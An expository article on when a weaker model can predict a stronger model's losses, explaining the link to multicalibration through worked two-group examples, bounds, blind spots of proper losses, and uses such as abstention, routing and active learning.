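# When a Weaker Model Can Predict a Stronger Model's Errors

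## What does it mean for a weaker model to audit a stronger one?

In loss prediction, one machine learning model forecasts how large an error another model will make on a given input. The forecasting model is often much smaller. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic network, or a company that rents a large language model, could not have built the system itself but still wants to know in advance where the system will fail. It is not obvious that a small model can help, because a large model that outputs probabilities already implies a forecast of its own errors, and the small model is useful only if it improves on that forecast.

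Engineers have trained loss predictors since at least 2019, with little theory to guide them. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved that, for yes/no questions, a loss predictor can beat the implied forecast only where the large model fails a condition called multicalibration.

### The strong predictor and its loss

Let x be an input, such as a patient's record or a loan application. Let y be 1 if some event happens (the patient has the disease, the borrower repays) and 0 if it doesn't. The model under audit, the strong predictor, takes x and estimates the probability that y is 1, written p(x). The true rate, p*(x), is the actual probability that y is 1 given x.

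No one can observe the true probability of an outcome. A borrower repays or defaults once, and the only evidence about how likely that was comes from other outcomes. Gopalan and Hu point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) that this makes prediction different from a task like sorting numbers, where everyone agrees what a correct answer is.

A loss is a penalty for a forecast, computed once the outcome is in. The standing example is squared loss, (y − p(x))². A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Squared loss is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate. A line of algebra shows why. If the true rate is q and the forecast is v, the expected squared loss is

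q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = q(1 − q) + (v − q)²

and the last term vanishes only when v = q. Not every reasonable-looking penalty has this property. Take the plain distance between forecast and outcome, with a true rate of 0.7. The honest forecast then costs 0.42 on average, while a forecast of 1 costs only 0.30, so the penalty rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the appeal of proper scores in just these terms: they encourage the forecaster to be honest.

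The right-hand side of the formula also splits the expected loss into two parts. The term q(1 − q) is due to chance, and no forecaster with the same input can remove it. The term (v − q)² is due to the predictor's own mistake. We cannot tell from a large average loss alone how much comes from each term.

### Calibration and multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction v of the cases to which it gives probability v. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain. Calibration is a useful but weak guarantee, because a forecaster who knows only how often it rains over the year, and announces that same probability every day, is perfectly calibrated.

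Suppose a population splits equally into groups A and B, and an event has a true probability of 0.9 for each person in A and 0.5 for each person in B. The strong predictor gives everyone 0.7. The event happens 70% of the time across the whole population, so the predictor is calibrated, but its prediction is off by 0.2 for every person.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern in lending. A bank's algorithm could give every member of a poor community that community's average repayment probability. The forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who could easily repay would be denied loans. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many subgroups at once, including overlapping ones.

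Gollakota and colleagues use a version built on test functions. A test function c takes the input and the prediction and returns a number between −1 and 1. Fix a class C of such functions. The multicalibration error of the predictor is

the largest value of |E[c(x, p(x)) (y − p(x))]| over all c in C

where E denotes the average over cases. The quantity y − p(x) is the predictor's error on a case, so the formula measures how strongly any function in the class correlates with the errors. If the answer is close to zero for every c, the predictor is multicalibrated with respect to C. A function that gives a clearly nonzero answer is a witness that it isn't.

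In the two-group case, the errors average +0.2 in A and −0.2 in B. If c returns 1 for members of A and −1 for members of B, its correlation with the errors is 0.2, so c is a witness. A test function that receives only the prediction cannot be a witness here. Because the prediction is 0.7 for everyone, such a function always returns the same number, and the errors cancel to zero.

Whether a predictor passes therefore depends on the class C. If C contained every possible function, only the true rate would pass, and no one can learn that from a limited sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for a smaller class by imagining an auditor who arrives after the outcomes are in and produces a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed their potential, or they may have been lucky. The paper therefore holds the predictor responsible only for sets that a computation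 of limited size could have picked out from the data beforehand. A weaker model is a computation of limited size, so this idea from the study of fairness also applies to auditing a stronger model with a weaker one.

### Forecasting the loss

If the strong predictor's probability p(x) were the true rate, its average squared loss on that input would be p(x)(1 − p(x)), which follows from the algebra above with v = q. This expected loss is the predictor's self-estimate. (Under logarithmic loss, the other common choice, it is the Shannon entropy of the forecast.) Anyone who has the prediction can calculate the self-estimate without data or training, and if the prediction is right, no forecast of the loss can do better on average. The self-estimate is therefore the natural baseline for an auditor, which adds no information by reproducing it.

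To do more, the auditor needs evidence, and in the basic setting it has a sample of cases with their true outcomes. The procedure is ordinary regression. For each case in the sample, the auditor runs the strong predictor, compares the prediction with the outcome, and records the loss. It then fits a function that maps whatever it can observe about a case to the recorded loss. The fitted function is the loss predictor, and its quality is its mean squared error on fresh cases. Gollakota and colleagues define its advantage as

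E[(loss − self-estimate)²] − E[(loss − loss predictor's forecast)²]

A positive advantage means that the auditor forecasts the strong predictor's losses better than the predictor's own probabilities do.

In the two-group case, the self-estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for everybody. The real expected losses differ:

| Group | True rate | Prediction | Self-estimate | Actual expected loss | Part due to chance | Part due to the predictor's mistake |
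|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Over the whole population the self-estimate is exactly right, since 0.13 and 0.29 average to 0.21. An auditor that can tell A from B forecasts 0.13 for one and 0.29 for the other. Its mean squared error is 0.0272, against 0.0336 for the self-estimate. The advantage of 0.0064 looks small because most of the variation in individual losses is random, and no auditor can forecast it. The difference between the groups is still easy to detect, because with a hundred labelled cases from each, the gap between their average losses is about seven times its standard error.

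The auditor does not have to be good at the strong predictor's task. Suppose that A and B are a small part of a much larger population, and that the strong predictor is excellent on the rest. A model whose only input is group membership would be a very poor replacement for the strong predictor, but it could still find this mistake.

### Three senses of "weaker"

An auditor can have less computing power than the strong predictor, with fewer parameters or a simpler family of functions. It can have less information about the input, such as a summary of a patient's record instead of the full record. Or it can have limited access to the predictor, receiving only the final probability and not the much richer information in the network's internal layers.

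Auditors with little computing power have worked in practice. *Multiaccuracy* (2018), an early paper on the subject, defines an auditor as a learning algorithm that takes a small labelled sample and looks for a function correlated with the predictor's errors. It used two very simple auditors, ridge regression and decision trees, and both identified subpopulations on which the audited model underperformed.

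Access and computing power partly substitute for each other. Gollakota and colleagues observe that an auditor powerful enough to rerun the strong predictor could recompute its internal layers from the input, so access to those layers matters most to an auditor with little computing power. But computation cannot recover a fact about the patient that is missing from the input.

An auditor can therefore be weaker overall and still have information the strong predictor lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network trained to screen X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that uses the network may have far less computing power than its makers, but it has the patient's history and the doctor's notes.

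*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from emergency rooms. It compares physicians' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 patients who had acute gastrointestinal bleeding with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that doctors compute from nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The physicians were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. Some of that gap is due to the physicians' caution, since they admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need admission and the rule admitted only 73%, but by accuracy alone the physicians were the weaker predictor.

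The researchers then paired patients whose nine inputs were identical and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the physicians knew nothing beyond those inputs, swapping should make the decisions worse about as often as better. Among 1,000 such pairs, it made them worse in 42, better in 2, and no different in the rest. So the physicians were using information that no algorithm restricted to the nine inputs, however powerful, could have had.

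An auditor can also extract more from the same input than the model it audits. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays and found no significant difference overall. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung for 148 of the patients, and within that group one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those without the condition, though the same radiologist missed 16% of those who had it. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so private knowledge of the patients can't explain this.

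This is weaker evidence than the emergency-room result. The study covered only eight programs, and another might have caught what they missed. It also treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as correct, so it would count habits common to the profession as skill.

### What people do with a loss forecast

One use is knowing when to abstain. A selective classifier answers only when a confidence score clears some threshold; otherwise it declines, perhaps passing the case to a person. Its performance therefore depends on the order in which the score ranks the cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts its correct answers first, and divide the shortfall into parts, including poor ranking. They find that the usual fix, rescaling the confidence scores until they are calibrated,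 does little to improve the ranking because rescaling rarely changes the order of the scores.

The two-group case is an extreme example because the self-estimate is 0.21 for everyone, so it can't be used to rank cases. A system that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time, and if it declines half the cases at random, it is still right on 70% of the rest. If it instead uses the loss forecast and declines group B, it is right on 90% of the rest.

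A system can also use loss forecasts to decide which model should handle a query. Many systems send each query to a small model first and pass it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) points out that this assumes low confidence marks errors the larger model would correct. But language models can be confident and wrong, or unsure about something that no larger model would get right either.

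In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) use a frozen model of about 4 billion parameters, the scout, which processes the query without generating any text. Simple linear models fitted to the scout's internal activations forecast each candidate model's chance of answering correctly and the length of its response. The candidates include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is roughly thirty times the scout's size. On a set of programming problems, a router using these forecasts reached 90% of the accuracy of deepseek-v4-flash, one of the strongest candidates, at 49% of the cost of sending every query to that model. For the same accuracy, the cost rose from 49% to 69% when the router used a fixed typical length for each candidate instead of the length forecasts.

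The oldest of these uses is choosing which data to label next. Labels from human experts are expensive, so it makes sense to label the cases that will improve the model most. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019) attaches a small loss-prediction module to the main model and trains the two together on an initial labelled set. The module then scores a large pool of unlabelled data, and people label the cases with the highest predicted losses.

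The two-group table shows a problem with that rule. The rule would use the whole budget on group B, where the expected loss is 0.29, but 0.25 of that loss is due to chance. A perfect predictor would reduce the loss by 0.04 per case in either group. A router that sent only the high-loss cases to a better model would make the same mistake. In this example, the absolute difference between the loss forecast and the self-estimate is a better guide. It is 0.08 in both groups, although the predictor does worse than its own probabilities imply in B and better than they imply in A.

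## When can a weaker model beat a stronger model's own estimate of its loss?

An auditor improves on the model's self-estimate if it can tell where the loss will be higher than the estimate and where it will be lower. Gollakota and colleagues proved that this is nearly the same ability as finding a multicalibration failure, and they gave bounds for converting one into the other. Each half of the proof starts by rewriting the loss and takes a few lines of algebra.

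### The loss as self-estimate plus residual

H(v) is the stronger model's estimate of its own loss when its prediction is v. For squared loss, H(v) = v(1 − v), which rises from 0 at v = 0 to a peak of 0.25 at v = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at v = 1.

We write H'(v) for the loss if the event happens minus the loss if it doesn't. For squared loss, this is (1 − v)² − v² = 1 − 2v. We use derivative notation because this difference equals the slope of H at v for any proper loss with a smooth H.

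H(v) is a weighted average of the two possible losses, with weight v on the loss if the event happens and 1 − v on the loss if it doesn't. If the event happens, the actual loss differs from that average by (1 − v)H'(v). If it doesn't, the difference is −vH'(v). One formula covers both cases:

loss − H(p) = (y − p) H'(p)

The left side is the residual, the part of the loss the self-estimate missed. The right side is the predictor's error multiplied by a number anyone can compute from the prediction. In the two-group case the prediction is 0.7 for everyone, so H(p) = 0.21 and H'(p) = 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40. If the event happens, the residual is 0.3 × (−0.40) = −0.12 and the loss is 0.09. If it doesn't, the residual is +0.28 and the loss is 0.49.

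The auditor has p, so it can compute H(p) and H'(p). The only unknown left in the loss is the residual y − p, so anything that helps forecast the residual also helps forecast the loss.

### The theorem

Let F be the class of loss predictors the auditor can choose from, such as decision trees of limited depth. Each f in F takes whatever the auditor can see about a case and returns a number between 0 and 1, the range in which the theorem assumes all losses to lie. Every f yields a test function:

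c = (f − H(p)) H'(p)

The first factor is the correction that f makes to the self-estimate. Let C be the class of all these tests. Then

½ × (best advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error over C ≤ √(best advantage in F')

The slightly larger class F' also contains, for each f, the blends (1 − β)H(p) + βf, where β runs from −1 to 1 and the blended values are cut off at 0 and 1. A β between 0 and 1 gives a forecast between the self-estimate H(p) and f, and a negative β moves the forecast from the self-estimate away from f.

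The left inequality limits the advantage of every loss predictor in F. If the multicalibration error over C is 0.001, none has an advantage above 0.002. The right inequality guarantees that some loss predictor in F' has an advantage of at least 0.01 if the multicalibration error is 0.1.

The theorem does not refer to the strong predictor's size or training. The tests in C take hardly more computation than the loss predictors they come from, since each needs only one run of f, a subtraction and a multiplication, so a class of small loss predictors matches a class of small tests. A small auditor therefore has a chance of beating a very large model's estimate of its own loss if, and only if, the large model makes a mistake that a small test can detect.

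What an auditor can find depends heavily on which tests it can compute. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women in a population spread evenly over two races and two sexes. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor that checks one attribute at a time finds no disparity. An auditor that can combine the two attributes finds that the classifier accepts everyone in some groups and no one in others. The example concerns equal acceptance rates, but the same limit applies to calibration. An auditor cannot detect a calibration error that cancels out within every group it can define.

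### A better forecast reveals an error

Let d = f − H(p) be the auditor's correction and r the residual. The self-estimate's squared error on a case is r², and the loss predictor's is (r − d)². Subtract the second from the first, average over cases, and the advantage becomes

advantage = 2E[d r] − E[d²]

The last term can only reduce the advantage, so the advantage is at most 2E[d r]. By the identity for the residual, E[d r] equals E[d H'(p) (y − p)], which is the correlation between the test c = d H'(p) and the predictor's errors. A loss predictor with advantage a therefore supplies a witness whose correlation with the errors is at least a/2. The auditor doesn't need to search for this witness, because it is the auditor's existing correction d multiplied by H'(p).

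In the two-group case the best forecasts are 0.13 for group A and 0.29 for group B, against a self-estimate of 0.21:

| Group | Average error, y − p | Average residual | Correction d | Test c = d × H'(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.032 |
| B | −0.2 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.032 |

The test has the same sign as the error in both groups, and its correlation with the errors is 0.032 × 0.2 = 0.0064. The average of d² is also 0.0064, so the advantage is 2 × 0.0064 − 0.0064 = 0.0064. If F contains only this loss predictor, the theorem bounds the multicalibration error between 0.0032 and 0.08, and the actual value is 0.0064.

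When a prediction is above 0.5, the loss is lower if the event happens than if it doesn't. So if losses in a group are lower than expected, the event must be happening more often than predicted, and the correction has the opposite sign from the test. An auditor that forecasts only the size of the loss therefore also gives the direction of the error.

The correlation of 0.0064 is smaller than the 0.2 achieved by the plain test, which returns 1 on A and −1 on B, because the auditor's correction is the same test multiplied by 0.032. The predictor is still off by 0.2 for everyone.

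### An error yields a better forecast

For the converse, suppose the auditor has a function d, with values between −1 and 1, for which E[d r] = b and b is positive. (If the correlation is negative, reversing the sign of d makes it positive, which is why F' allows negative β.) The function points in the right direction on average, but it may be much too large to use as a correction. So the auditor adds only b × d to the self-estimate. The formula for the advantage then gives

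advantage = 2b × b − b² E[d²] ≥ b²

because d² is never more than 1. If the new forecast falls below 0 or above 1, cutting it off at the boundary can only bring it closer to the loss, which lies inside that range.

Scaling the correction down is essential. The table below shows four loss predictors for the two-group case, all of which rank B above A.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | E[d r] | Advantage |
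|---|---|---|---|
| 0.202 | 0.218 | 0.00064 | 0.0012 |
| 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0128 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | −0.254 |

As the corrections grow, the correlation keeps rising, but the advantage peaks at the true expected losses and then falls. The last loss predictor is far worse than the self-estimate, yet it yields the strongest witness of the four. It becomes useful only after blending. With β = 0.04, its forecasts become about 0.202 and 0.242, and its advantage is 0.0027, above the guaranteed 0.04² = 0.0016. The right side of the theorem refers to F' rather than F because F might contain only forecasts this extreme, in which case no member of F would have any advantage.

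### Why one of the bounds is a square

The theorem places the best advantage between the square of the multicalibration error and twice that error. These bounds differ by a large factor when the error is small. For example, if the multicalibration error is 0.01, the best advantage can be as small as 0.0001 or as large as 0.02.

A sharper proof would not close this gap, because real cases come close to both ends. In the first row of the table, the advantage is almost twice the correlation, which is near one end. A d that returns −1 on A and +1 on B reaches the other end. Its correlation with the residual is 0.08, and adding 0.08 × d to the self-estimate gives forecasts of 0.13 on A and 0.29 on B. The advantage of these forecasts is 0.0064, the square of 0.08.

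The missing information is the typical size of d. If the average of d² is m, the best multiple of d to add is b/m, which gives an advantage of b²/m. An auditor can estimate m from the inputs and predictions, without outcomes. For the wild loss predictor in the last row, m is about 0.33, and using the best multiple raises the advantage from 0.0027 to 0.0048.

The two quantities in the theorem are therefore not interchangeable as measurements. Rabanser and Papernot restate the result for classifiers that decide when to abstain, and use it to argue that how well such a classifier ranks its cases depends on how well it can forecast its own mistakes. They write that an advantage is possible exactly when there is a multicalibration violation of "similar magnitude". They are right about when an advantage exists but overstate how closely the sizes match, as the pair 0.08 and 0.0064 shows.

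Gopalan, Kim and Reingold prove a related result in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*. Their adversary groups cases by the prediction they received and picks the rival model with the lowest squared loss on each group. A predictor can match this adversary if and only if it satisfies a version of multicalibration, and converting between the two guarantees again worsens the error at most quadratically. The adversary predicts the outcome, whereas a loss predictor forecasts the strong predictor's loss, but in both settings a rival can gain only where multicalibration fails.

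### How many outcomes the auditor needs

An advantage measured on a sample could be luck. Suppose the auditor has already fitted its loss predictor and now checks it on fresh cases. The difference between the two squared errors on each case is 2dr − d². In the two-group case, this difference averages 0.0064 and has a standard deviation of about 0.026, so with about 70 fresh outcomes the expected result is two standard errors above zero.

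Smaller errors take much more data to detect, even with a test that doesn't involve the square in the theorem. If the predictor were off by 0.02 in each group instead of 0.2, the best advantage would fall a hundredfold, to 0.000064. The random variation in the comparison would also shrink, because the corrections would be smaller, and the auditor would need about 8,400 outcomes to demonstrate the advantage. Testing the correlation between the errors and the group directly would take about 2,100. In the original example, the two tests take 68 and 17 outcomes. Demonstrating an advantage therefore takes four times as much data in both cases as demonstrating the correlation behind it, and both requirements grow roughly with the inverse square of the error.

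These figures apply to an auditor that checks one loss predictor chosen beforehand. An auditor that searches through many candidates needs somewhat more data, because some of them will fit the sample by chance. Kearns and colleagues consider the 2^d groups defined by combinations of d attributes, and note that the sample needed to estimate a rate accurately for all of them grows only in proportion to d. With thirty attributes there are about a billion groups, but the sample needed is proportional to thirty.

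### What the auditor can do with an error

A witness is also a recipe for improving the strong predictor. Suppose a test function c has correlation b with the errors, so that E[c (y − p)] = b > 0. Replace the prediction p by p + bc, cut off at 0 and 1. The argument is the one for loss forecasts with the outcome in place of the loss:

reduction in squared loss ≥ 2b × b − b² E[c²] ≥ b²

In the two-group case, if c is +1 on A and −1 on B, then b = 0.2. The prediction becomes 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, which are the true rates. The average squared loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17, a reduction of b² = 0.04. The remaining 0.17 is due to chance.

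The auditor should rescale the witness so that its largest value is 1 before using it. The witness taken directly from the loss predictor was +0.032 on A and −0.032 on B, with correlation 0.0064. Without rescaling, it would move each prediction by only 0.0002 and lower the loss by 0.00008.

With an accurate loss forecast the auditor can skip the witness and solve for the true rate. The identity for the residual, averaged over outcomes at a given input, rearranges to

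true rate = p + (expected loss − H(p)) / H'(p)

The formula gives 0.7 + (0.13 − 0.21)/(−0.40) = 0.9 for group A and 0.7 + (0.29 − 0.21)/(−0.40) = 0.5 for group B. It fails at a blind spot, where H'(p) is zero, and near a blind spot it magnifies any error in the loss forecast.

None of this requires access to the strong predictor's internals, since the auditor adjusts only the output. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues built their original algorithm from such repairs. It finds a group of cases whose average prediction differs from the average outcome, shifts the predictions for that group, and searches again. The search must end because every repair brings the predictions closer to the true rates by at least a fixed amount, and the distance cannot fall below zero. In the version that Gollakota and colleagues use, a search for errors with correlation α ends after at most 4/α² repairs, which is 400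 for α = 0.1.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting a model's predictions for some groups needn't hurt accuracy elsewhere, provided the final predictor is also calibrated within each set of cases to which the original gave about the same prediction. The final predictor's squared distance from the true rates is then lower than the original's by at least the squared distance between the two predictors, minus a small allowance for approximation. A large change is therefore always an improvement. An organisation that finds a way to beat a model's self-estimate can usually use it to correct the model's probabilities as well as to issue warnings about the model.

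When many rounds use the same sample, each repair changes the predictions and therefore the groups that the next round checks. This violates an assumption behind the usual statistical guarantees, that the questions were fixed before anyone looked at the data. Drawing a fresh sample for every repair would avoid the problem but require many more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use methods from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to answers so that they reveal little about any single record. These answers cannot depend too closely on chance features of one sample, so the same sample can be used for many rounds.

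### The cost of finding an error

Gollakota and colleagues sum up their theorem by saying that useful loss prediction is "no easier (and not much harder)" than auditing for multicalibration. It is no easier because every loss predictor with an advantage contains a witness, so an efficient method of training good loss predictors would also be an efficient method of auditing. It is not much harder because scaling and addition turn a witness of the right form into a loss predictor, whose advantage is at worst the square of the witness's correlation.

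The theorem concerns the best member of a class but doesn't show how to find it, so it leaves open how hard auditing is. An auditor could check every test in C, but with a billion groups this is slow, and for richer classes it is impossible. The auditor needs a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that receives examples, each with a numerical label between −1 and 1, and searches a given class for a function that correlates with the labels. If some function in the class has correlation α, the algorithm must, with high probability, return one with correlation at least α/2. It is "weak" because it may find only part of the available correlation, and "agnostic" because it requires no assumptions about how the labels arose. The auditor supplies the strong predictor's errors as the labels.

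This requirement cannot be avoided. If a predictor gives every case the overall rate of the event, finding a witness against it means finding a function that correlates with the outcome itself, which is an ordinary learning problem. An auditor that succeeded against every predictor could therefore solve every learning problem of this type. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a related equivalence between learning a multicalibrated predictor and weak agnostic learning, and Kearns and colleagues proved one between weak agnostic learning and auditing acceptance rates and false positive rates across groups.

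Weak agnostic learning can be extremely hard even for simple classes. A halfspace, one of the simplest rules in machine learning, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. If some halfspace classifies every case correctly, an efficient algorithm can find one. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) proves that if the best halfspace is wrong in even a tiny fraction of cases, then in the worst case no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even if it can use a rule of any form.

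The construction places points in thin, evenly spaced layers along a secret direction, and the layers alternate between the two labels. Someone who knows the direction can read the label off a point's position. Without the direction, no efficient algorithm can tell the points from random noise or the labels from coin tosses. The simple rule that separates the labels is a polynomial in the original coordinates, and it becomes a halfspace when every product of coordinates is treated as a separate input. A strong predictor that gave 50% on such data would be badly wrong on nearly every case. The separating rule would reveal this, but no auditor could find it in a reasonable time.

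The proof depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography that no algorithm can solve certain lattice problems much faster than exponential time. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two of its points. Earlier hardness proofs for halfspaces relied on less well-understood assumptions about random instances of logic problems.

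The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that, in theory, attacks some lattice problems far faster than earlier methods. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices. Anthropic found no improved quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that these lattices are secure. Tiegel's assumption concerns lattices in general, so the hardness result still stands.

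Worst-case hardness is weak evidence that a typical audit will be hard. People train neural networks every day, although the corresponding learning problems are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that the equivalence between auditing and learning can also help the auditor. It holds for each data distribution separately, so a standard learning method that does well on a particular data set can also audit on that data set. They tried this on records of communities and crime, with groups defined by halfspaces over 18 protected attributes. Fast, simple regression methods served as the auditor, and they were good enough to guide the training of classifiers that had roughly equal false positive rates across these groups and still made useful predictions.

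Loss prediction also requires only regression, and Gollakota and colleagues propose it as a practical audit because any good regression library will do. In their experiments on tabular data, the loss predictor's advantage over the model's own estimate rose with the multicalibration error. An auditor that doesn't need to predict the loss can regress on the outcomes instead. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that achieves multicalibration using only repeated squared-error regression on the outcomes.

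The difficulty of the search does affect how to interpret a failed audit. A loss predictor that beats the self-estimate on enough fresh cases is strong evidence of an error in the strong predictor, no matter how the auditor found it. If the loss predictor only ties, the strong predictor may be multicalibrated with respect to the class, or the regression may have missed a better loss predictor. Trying several learning methods makes the second explanation less likely, but on data like Tiegel's, every efficient method would produce a tie.

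## Does the answer depend on how error is measured?

An audit can also end in a tie because of the loss the auditor chose to forecast. Suppose the strong predictor gives every case a probability of 0.5. Its squared loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The self-estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is exactly right every time, so no loss predictor can improve on it. The predictions may still be very poor. If the true rate is 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B, correct forecasts would cut the average loss from 0.25 to 0.09.

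### Blind spots

Gollakota and colleagues call a prediction v a blind spot if H'(v) = 0, which means that the loss is the same whatever the outcome. Squared loss and logarithmic loss both have their blind spot at 0.5, and any strictly proper loss (one for which the true rate is the only best forecast) has at most one. A predictor at a blind spot can be wrong even on average. If the event happened every time, a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a squared loss of 0.25 per case, as the self-estimate implies.

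Errors near a blind spot count for little as well. At a given input the residual averages (p* − p)H'(p), and the best possible loss predictor adds exactly that amount to the self-estimate. Its advantage is therefore

E[H'(p)² (p* − p)²]

The table applies this formula to squared loss, with two groups of equal size that receive the same prediction.

| Prediction | True rates | H'(p) | Best advantage | Loss that correct forecasts would remove |
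|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0064 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0064 | 0.01 |

An error of 0.2 gives the auditor one-sixteenth as much advantage at a prediction of 0.55 as at 0.7, although correcting it would reduce the loss by the same amount. The error at 0.55 is not much harder to confirm, because the noise in the losses shrinks along with the signal. Confirming it takes about 83 fresh outcomes, compared with 68 at 0.7. The difficulty arises earlier, when the auditor fits its loss predictor, because a regression over a whole population gains most where H'(p) is large and may never use its limited capacity on cases near 0.5.

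Even when a loss has blind spots, a loss predictor with an advantage proves that multicalibration fails. The converse needs a qualification, because every test in the theorem's class C contains the factor H'(p), which is zero at p = 0.5. The constant forecast of 0.5 has a multicalibration error of 0.4 under the plain test that returns 1 on A and −1 on B, but its error over C is zero. Multicalibration can therefore fail badly without giving the auditor any advantage.

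This doesn't matter to a user who only wants to be warned of unusually large squared losses, because there are none. But a user looking for mistakes could miss all of them, and some may be deliberate. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, showed that an organisation can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to deny people service while the model stays accurate overall. If the model expressed this false uncertainty as a probability of 0.5 on a yes/no question, a squared-loss audit would find nothing wrong.

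### Moving the blind spot

Adding 0.25 to the loss whenever the event happens fixes this. The added amount doesn't depend on the forecast, so the true rate remains the best forecast and the loss stays proper. It is also the same for every predictor, so it never changes which of two predictors is better. But a forecast of 0.5 now has a loss of 0.5 if the event happens and 0.25 if it doesn't, so the auditor has something to predict.

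With the charge, H'(v) becomes 1.25 − 2v, and the blind spot moves to 0.625. The self-estimate at 0.5 is 0.375, while the expected loss is 0.475 in group A and 0.275 in group B. An auditor that can tell the groups apart corrects the self-estimate by 0.1 in each, for an advantage of 0.01. (Losses now run up to 1.25. Dividing them by 1.25, to fit the theorem's range, makes the advantage 0.0064.)

Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with a few losses that have different blind spots, so that an error hidden by one loss shows up under another. A single loss can also be enough if it adds k when the event happens and k is greater than 1, because the blind spot is at (1 + k)/2, which is then outside the range of possible predictions. But such a loss depends mostly on whether the event happened, so forecasting it is nearly the same task as forecasting the event.

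### Models that output decisions

Many models give a decision instead of a probability, and users score them as right or wrong, so these models provide no estimate of their own error for another model to beat. Gollakota and colleagues construct such an estimate, provided that the model is swap-optimal, meaning that no rule for replacing its outputs would lower its average loss. An image classifier, for example, shouldn't improve when someone changes every "cat" to "dog". For a yes/no classifier, the condition is that the event happens in at least half of the cases that get a "yes" and in at most half of those that get a "no". This is a weak requirement, and if a model fails it, anyone with labelled cases can repair the model by making the swap that lowers its loss.

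Let h(x) be the model's decision. The latent probability is

p_h(x) = E[y | h(x)]

which is how often the event happens among all cases that get the same decision. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a model is swap-optimal exactly when each of its decisions is the best one for somebody who believes p_h. The loss, rewritten as a function of p_h, is then proper, and the theorem applies with p_h in place of p.

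Suppose a classifier always answers "yes" in the original two-group case, where the true rates are 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. Its latent probability is 0.7, and it estimates its own error rate as 0.3. The real error rates are 0.1 in A and 0.5 in B, so an auditor that can tell the groups apart has an advantage of 0.04, about six times the figure for squared loss. The advantage is larger because right-or-wrong scoring reveals the outcome completely, with H' equal to −1 for every "yes" and +1 for every "no".

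An auditor's advantage means less against this classifier than against a model that outputs probabilities. If the true rates were 0.9 and 0.6 instead, answering "yes" would be the best decision for everyone. The latent probability would be 0.75 and the error rates 0.1 and 0.4, so the auditor would still have an advantage of 0.0225. Its forecasts would help decide which cases to send to a person, but they wouldn't reveal a wrong decision. The multicalibration failure would be in the latent probability, which the auditor worked out from labelled data and the classifier never output.

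### Many losses at once

A hospital and an insurer may use the same predictor but be harmed differently by its mistakes. Each could train a loss predictor for its own loss, but the self-estimate needs no training, whichever proper loss the user picks. It would be convenient to have one predictor whose self-estimates are hard to beat under every loss a user might choose.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that if multicalibration error is measured over the tests (f − H(p))H'(p) for every loss in a family, no loss predictor in F can have an advantage of more than twice that error under any of those losses. The proof applies the earlier theorem to one loss at a time. If the family includes a loss whose blind spot differs from that of squared loss, a predictor can't pass these tests just because its forecasts fall in the blind spot of squared loss, so the constant forecast of 0.5 would fail.

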